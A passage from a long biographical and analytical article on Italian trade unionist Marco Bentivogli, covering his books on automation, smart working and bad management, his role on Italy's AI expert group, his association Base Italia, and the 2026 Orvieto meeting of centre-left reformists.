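The government did not need the manifesto to take up blockchain. Di Maio had already included it in his programme in July, according to Pellicanò (2019) in *Ministry of Economic Development sets up two groups of experts*. In September the ministry invited applications for an expert group, which first met in January 2019. A summary of the strategy that followed, *Sintesi della strategia nazionale*, mentions more than 1,000 blockchain projects since 2016 but lists uncertain rules and poor awareness among the main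 obstacles in Italy. Nothing suggests that the manifesto changed how anyone in the metal industry was hired, paid or trained.

### Two books on machines and factories

Bentivogli gave his fullest answer to the fear of automation in *Contrordine compagni* (Rizzoli, 2019). The title, roughly "Counter-order, comrades", is an old joke about Communists who change their opinions when told to, and the subtitle describes the book as a manual of resistance to technophobia. According to the publisher's summary on Bazzacco's *Contrordine compagni* page, he attacks those who preach that machines will only wipe out jobs and that someone should stop them. He wants people to anticipate and design the change so that new work makes up for the work that disappears. He says this has happened wherever governments and companies took the right measures, and he assigns much of the task to schools, workplace training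 and a "smart" union. He argues that the left should talk about people's future instead of their fears.

He returned to the theme in an essay for *Per il governo dell'innovazione digitale nel Paese* (2020), a collection from The Innovation Group, a consultancy whose advisory board he sat on.

Forecasts at the time gave him some support. The Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico's draft AI strategy, *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2019), cited a Politecnico di Milano estimate that machines could take over 3.6 million Italian jobs within fifteen years. Over the same period, the country could be short of 4.7 million workers. But much of that shortage comes from an ageing population, and the totals do not show whether a displaced machine operator could do one of the vacant jobs. Garbellini and Gaddi had raised a different problem in their attack on the Calenda plan. They expected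 employment to grow in countries that make the new technology, and doubted that skilled users of it would gain much.

*Fabbrica futuro* (Egea, 2019) is more concrete. Bentivogli and Diodato Pirone, a journalist at Il Messaggero, toured Fiat Chrysler's Italian plants and talked to workers, technicians, engineers and managers. At Cassino, south of Rome, they met Silvia, who used a tablet to check quality on the line that built the Alfa Romeo Giulia and Stelvio. Her predecessors had used wrenches and screwdrivers. They also visited Pomigliano, once the group's disgrace, which sent a team to Detroit to teach Americans how to organise a line.

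The book credits Sergio Marchionne with much of this. By its account, the hot water in Mirafiori's showers had been turned off when he arrived, and he left behind rebuilt factories where workers were asked to think and make suggestions. Its authors expected some readers to call it an ode to him.

ItalyPost's reviewer was sympathetic but found it exaggerated to say that nobody in Italy had described factories honestly for thirty years, and asked whether the unions were not often the first to change the subject. The reviewer also noted unresolved issues at Mirafiori and Alfa Romeo.

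The book's main statistic is that Fiat Chrysler's Italian workforce grew by 3.8%, or 3,200 jobs, in Marchionne's 14 years. The reviewer should have treated this figure more cautiously, because Italian workers on state-funded layoff pay still count as employees, so the headcount can rise while some of them aren't working. Bentivogli had also long defended the agreements that governed these plants, and Silvia's tablet is an example of what the work had become at its best.

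Castelvecchi also published *Europa, non rimanere da sola!* ("Europe, don't be left alone!") in 2019, which Bentivogli wrote with José Mujica, the former president of Uruguay.

### The ministry's AI experts and the Vatican

Di Maio's ministry sought experts on artificial intelligence and blockchain at the same time. Bentivogli's seat in the artificial intelligence group dates from 2018 according to his CV, but from January 2019 according to 5G Italy. The dates differ because the group was set up before it began work. The ministry's draft strategy dates the creation of the 30-member group to the end of 2018, and Pellicanò dates its first meeting to 21 January 2019. Bentivogli presumably held one of the ten places for the labour market, the professions, consumers and civil society.

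The experts had met six times by May and published their report in July as the Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019). They sounded more worried about work than Bentivogli usually did. They wrote that the quality of jobs mattered even more than their number, and that employers who used algorithms to recruit and monitor people often ended up discriminating against them and weakening their right to rest.

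The group recommended a right to training for everyone, employed or not, with special courses for people in declining industries. The same approach would cover workers on layoff pay and recipients of the citizenship income. A portable "work passport" would record skills gained in jobs and courses, and specialist advisers would help people move out of disappearing occupations. The group also wanted collective representation for precarious and self-employed workers, through unions or new online forms of dialogue, and close monitoring of stress and mental health. To speed up adoption, it proposed subsidies for firms that hired AI researchers on contracts of at least three years.

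The right to training closely matches what Bentivogli had campaigned for, but the report does not show who wrote which part. The proposals did not bind the government, but they contributed to the national AI programme of 2021, according to the *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* (Governo italiano, 2024).

By his own account, Bentivogli began working with the Vatican in October 2019, when he contributed a paper on the future of work to a project of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. In February 2020 a different body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, issued the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed. It asks developers to make AI systems transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. In the CV held by the Ministero dell'Interno, Bentivogli says he was a member of the academy group that developed the document. The claim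 is plausible, since Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who was closely involved in the Call, had served with him on the ministry's expert group. How much Bentivogli contributed to the text is unknown.

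## Base Italia, later books and commentary, 2020 to 2026

In the three years after he left FIM, Bentivogli taught at business schools, wrote newspaper columns and three books, led a new association called Base Italia and stood for the Senate. He had argued mostly about factories as general secretary, but now wrote more about offices and the people who run them.

### A "civic start-up"

Bentivogli was the coordinator of Base Italia by 2021, when the conference organiser 5G Italy introduced him under that title. In his 2022 CV, he also calls himself its founder, on a line that begins with the year 2017 and first mentions his membership of another association, Noi Copernicani ("We Copernicans"). The year probably refers to that membership. In 2017 he was still leading FIM and telling its congress that the union stayed out of every party's campaigns, so he is unlikely to have founded a political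 association then. He more likely founded Base Italia in the months after he resigned.

He had tried something similar in 2018, when he wrote an appeal in la Repubblica titled *Un'alleanza per guidare l'Italia* ("An alliance to lead Italy") with the sociologist Mauro Magatti, the demographer Alessandro Rosina and the economist Leonardo Becchetti. The title suggests he already wanted a role in national politics while he ran the metalworkers' union.

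The jacket of his 2023 book describes Base Italia as a *startup civica indipendente*, an independent civic start-up, and FIRSTonline repeated the description. The phrase is a slogan, not a legal category. "Civic" places Base Italia among citizens' groups, outside the political parties. "Think tank" would describe part of its work equally well, because it brings academics and politicians together to agree on policy. Bentivogli's CV and speaker biographies do not list its co-founders, funders or number of members, and without that information readers cannot judge how independent it is.

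As coordinator of Base Italia, Bentivogli also speaks on subjects other than industry. The Università di Perugia's *Il ruolo politico del Volontariato e del Terzo Settore* advertised a conference on volunteering and politics, probably in November 2025, with him on the programme. The organisers wrote that charities and voluntary groups had to revive civic responsibility as well as provide services. Bentivogli has volunteered since 1985, and in 2020 he joined Ancona's civil protection volunteers, helping with logistics during the pandemic.

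The biographies that accompany such appearances should be read with some care. The Festival dell'Economia's biography lists him as a collaborator on the Industry 4.0 plan in 2016 but does not specify what he did. His own CV does not mention this collaboration, although it includes entries as minor as a five-day mission and a basic radio course.

### Business schools and newspapers

Most of Bentivogli's academic work has been at the Politecnico di Milano, Italy's largest technical university. He began working with a team at its business school in 2019. In 2021 he taught at MADE, the Politecnico's competence centre for Industry 4.0, and helped design its training programme. FIM had earlier published a green paper on the scheme MADE belongs to. From 2020 to 2022 he also worked with Cefriel, a research and training consortium linked to the university.

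He came to research late. He completed a master's degree in economics and politics at La Sapienza in Rome in January 2020, six months before he left FIM. In February 2022 he began research for a doctorate in management engineering at the Politecnico. That year he also studied new ways of organising work and taught the subject at its business school. 5G Italy called him a "professor of practice", a title that business schools give to people they hire for their experience. The title fits him because his authority on the subject came from negotiating, and his books are polemics and guides.

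He also advised companies, joining an advisory board on the green transition at Maire Tecnimont, a large engineering group, in June 2021. None of this is improper for a former union leader, but it changed his audience from union members, who could vote him out as general secretary, to mainly managers and the future managers taught at a business school.

Bentivogli's CV lists columns in 2020 and 2021 for la Repubblica, Il Foglio, L'Espresso and Fortune. 5G Italy also lists Il Messaggero and Il Sole 24 Ore, which is owned by the employers' federation Confindustria. Few Italian trade unionists have had access to such a range of papers, from the centre-left to the employers' daily.

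### Smart working and care

In 2020 Bentivogli wrote a manifesto on "smart working" with Franco Amicucci, who runs a training company, and Raoul Nacamulli, a professor of business organisation. Italians use the English term for what a 2017 law calls *lavoro agile*, in which employees work partly away from the company's premises, without a fixed place or fixed hours. Few people had tried it before the pandemic sent much of the country's office staff home in March 2020. Bentivogli followed the manifesto with a book, *InDipendenti. Guida allo smart working* (Rubbettino, 2020). The capital D marks a pun on *dipendenti* ("employees", literally "dependents") and *indipendenti* ("independent").

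The pun expresses the idea that remote employees gain some of the freedom of the self-employed while keeping an employee's contract, because an employer who cannot see them at their desks has to judge them by what they produce. This works only if the goals are reasonable. If a manager sets them too high, the employee works longer hours at home and nobody notices. Bentivogli later called this danger "digital piecework", after the old system of paying factory workers by the item.

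Smart working also offers little to many of the people he used to represent, because welders and assembly workers cannot do their jobs from home. A union that bargains for it therefore has to explain to factory workers why office staff have gained a freedom that costs the company almost nothing, and whether factory workers will get something in return, such as more control over shifts.

*Il lavoro che ci salverà* ("The work that will save us"), published in 2021 by the Catholic publisher San Paolo, has a broader theme. Its subtitle refers to "care, innovation and redemption". Bentivogli later explained care as looking after oneself and others, and he wants it to be part of every job instead of something people do after work. The title also fits his long-standing objection to basic income, since he expects work to give people something that a payment cannot.

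### The Senate candidacy of 2022

From 9 to 13 June 2022, less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bentivogli joined a mission of civilian peace volunteers to Kyiv. That September he stood for the Senate in the general election that brought Giorgia Meloni to power, but did not win a seat.

Italian law requires parties to publish their candidates' CVs, which the interior ministry collects on its website. That is why such a detailed account of his life is public. It is also a reason to read the account as a campaign document, since a candidate who began in casual jobs has an obvious interest in telling voters about them.

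The candidacy was a clear break with his union years. The CISL has long barred its officials from holding political office while in their posts, to guarantee its independence from the parties. Some critics had already found his 2018 programme with Carlo Calenda too political for a union leader. By 2022 that objection no longer applied, because he did not represent any union's members.

### *Licenziate i padroni*

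On 14 November 2023, Bentivogli published a book whose title means "Fire the bosses" and whose subtitle means "How the bosses have ruined work". *Padrone* is the labour movement's old word for an owner or master. Bentivogli extends it to managers, petty supervisors and heads of human resources, who he thinks have adopted the owners' worst habits. FIRSTonline recommended the book as "absolutely not to be missed".

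His explanation starts with how people get to the top. He argues that Italy has plenty of capital but few capitalists, because wealth is inherited and companies promote loyal friends who went to the same schools and belong to the same clubs. Mediocre people who rise this way feel insecure, he says, so they try to control everyone below them. He compares some personnel managers to sheepdogs. He says their control feeds their vanity and stifles productivity and what he calls *BenVivere*, "living well". He particularly dislikes companies where everyone uses the informal *tu* and talks of being one big family while power works exactly as before. He thinks this is worse than the old paternalism because it is less sincere.

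He also directs the charge at politics, the public administration and the unions, and one section is headed "Mediocre bosses look for mediocre trade unionists". This continues his 2017 attack on unions that ignored merit. But he had also wanted loyalty to count in choosing union officials, and a company that promotes loyal people could defend itself with much the same argument.

The book is also hard to reconcile with his praise for Marchionne's factories in *Fabbrica futuro*. Bentivogli could reply that he is criticizing incapable bosses and that Marchionne was a capable one. Yet the Pomigliano plant, under the agreement that FIM signed, combined close control with high productivity. His theory that control stifles output is more convincing for offices, where managers often cannot measure the work and count hours attended instead.

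The chapter on offices is called *L'abuso d'ufficio*, the name of a crime by public officials, which can also mean "overuse of the office". Bentivogli asks whether to abolish offices, proposes working "less, but better" and mocks the "desk-centred box factory" of Fantozzi, the humiliated clerk of Italian film comedies. But he does not want everyone to work from home. He argues against "opposite extremisms", and a later chapter treats the factory and the office as communities. This is a sensible correction to the enthusiasm for remote work in 2020, since new employees learn a good deal by sitting near experienced ones.

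He then turns to the meaning of work and gives three symptoms of an emergency: the "great resignation", the wave of people leaving their jobs after the pandemic; "quiet quitting", or doing no more than the contract requires; and what he calls the "great escape". The great resignation is weak evidence of unhappiness. People resign more readily when they can find another job, so many resignations may reflect a good labour market as much as bad bosses.

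He also examines companies that advertise their good works, under the heading "They did good things too", a cliché Italians use about Mussolini. He complains that firms reporting on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record write "social" with a small "s". He recommends instead the "civil economy", a school of thought that includes Becchetti and judges a business by what it contributes to the people around it as well as by its profit.

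### Generative AI and the controlling boss

The last and longest chapter, about a fifth of the book, deals with AI. Bentivogli calls the people who will work with it *OperAi*, a pun on *operai*, the Italian word for manual workers. The book appeared a year after ChatGPT, and he had to update the argument of *Contrordine compagni*, which centred on robots. Chatbots can draft letters and summarise reports, so they affect the office staff who had become his main subject.

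Bentivogli remains generally hopeful, and one of his headings is "Catastrophism will not save us". He thinks AI can strengthen what is essentially human in work by taking over the routine part of a job and leaving people more time for judgement, relationships and care. But until recently, only humans could work with language. If AI keeps taking on such tasks, an employee who has moved to "human" work may have to move again. Bentivogli ends the chapter by asking what remains for humans, and a good answer would have to stay valid for more than one generation of software.

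He also asks what to do with the resources that AI frees. If a clerk who spent eight hours on a set of invoices now needs five, the company can give the clerk three hours off, use them for training, assign more invoices or employ fewer clerks. The technology does not determine which it chooses. The question connects the chapter with the rest of the book, because a boss obsessed with control is unlikely to give the clerk time off. Bentivogli calls for a change of mentality along with the new tools.

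Much the same is true of bias, which he discusses in a separate section. A hiring system learns from a company's past decisions. If the company used to promote friends of friends, as Bentivogli says many Italian firms do, the system may learn to prefer applicants who resemble them, and its choices will look objective. AI can also count keystrokes and messages more thoroughly than any human supervisor. The ministry's expert group, on which he sat, had warned in 2019 about algorithms that discriminate and monitor. His 2023 book gives reason to expect that many Italian managers would want such tools.

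In Vicenza in June 2026, Bentivogli complained about the slow adoption of AI and about its use as an excuse for job cuts. The two complaints are consistent, since a company that has barely introduced AI can hardly have replaced many people with it. But slow adoption also leaves his hopeful forecast that AI will improve jobs largely untested. And by focusing on announced cuts, he could miss companies that use software to do junior employees' work and stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Determining whether AI is a pretext or is really replacing workers would require comparing both hiring and dismissals in similar firms with and without AI.

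### Orvieto, October 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Base Italia moved closer to party politics. With a general election due in 2027, the centre-left parties were discussing primaries to choose a joint candidate for prime minister. The moderate "reformist" minority in the largest of these parties, the Democratic Party (PD), wanted to challenge its leader, Elly Schlein. In late September the reformists put forward Giorgio Gori, a member of the European Parliament, according to il Giornale's *I riformisti del Pd lanciano Gori ma sognano Renzi* (2026). Their spokesman Lorenzo Guerini told the Five Star Movement, the PD's main ally, that support for Ukraine was a decisive condition.

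Cavalli (2026) reported in *Tra primarie e Statuto Pd, Schlein verso l'Assemblea del partito* that the party leadership was already considering a rule to keep Gori out. On 18 October the PD's national assembly resolved, by 578 votes to 3, that Schlein would be its only candidate in any coalition primary. The 26 who abstained were the reformists, who said the decision strained the party's statute. These figures come from Linkiesta's preview of the Orvieto meeting, carried in Zazoom's *A Orvieto i riformisti vogliono dare al centrosinistra un metodo per governare* (2026).

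The voting system partly explains why the dispute was so heated. In a single round, two PD candidates would split the party's vote and might let Giuseppe Conte, the Five Star leader, win. A run-off reduces that risk because PD voters can reunite behind whichever of their candidates reaches it. Schlein's supporters therefore had a practical reason to want a single PD candidate, while the reformists had a reason to want two rounds. Cavalli wrote that they were already counting the votes for a run-off.

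A week after the PD's vote, on 24 and 25 October, the reformists met in Orvieto under the title "Riformisti, un passo avanti" ("Reformists, a step forward"). Base Italia convened the meeting with Libertà Eguale, an older association of centre-left reformists whose president is the constitutional lawyer Stefano Ceccanti. They invited people who had left the PD or never joined it, and planned to work out a common position on Ukraine, institutions, energy and the economy. Zazoom's *LibertàEguale L'associazione vedrà tutti i riformisti da Fassino a Gori* (2026), which carried an article from Quotidiano.net, described a long-distance duel with a rival PD faction meeting in Montepulciano the same weekend. Another group, Più Uno, had just presented 43 proposals, including two-round open primaries.

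Bentivogli gave the opening report on the second day, according to Radio Radicale's *Assemblea Nazionale "Riformisti, un passo avanti" (seconda giornata)* (2026). The economists Sandro Trento and Marco Leonardi spoke next, followed by Gori, and the philosopher Claudia Mancina closed the meeting. Since two of the speakers were economists, the session probably dealt largely with growth and work, which are Bentivogli's own subjects.

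He had his own reasons to be there. He had gone to Kyiv in 2022 and had opposed the Five Star Movement's citizenship income. He had probably also known Gori for years, since a Gori joined him in a July 2020 appeal for 5G networks, when Giorgio Gori was mayor of Bergamo. His position on primaries had changed. In 2014 he had been wary of them for choosing union leaders, but he now shared a platform with politicians who were demanding them. The cases differ, because a coalition asks the whole electorate to trust its candidate, while a union leader represents only members.

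The assembly intervened in a party dispute, and Base Italia can hardly claim to be neutral in it. But the assembly did not create a new party. The reformists who met in Orvieto wanted to change the centre-left's leadership and programme, and most of their influence still depended on the PD. The PD's own assembly had just outvoted them by more than twenty to one.
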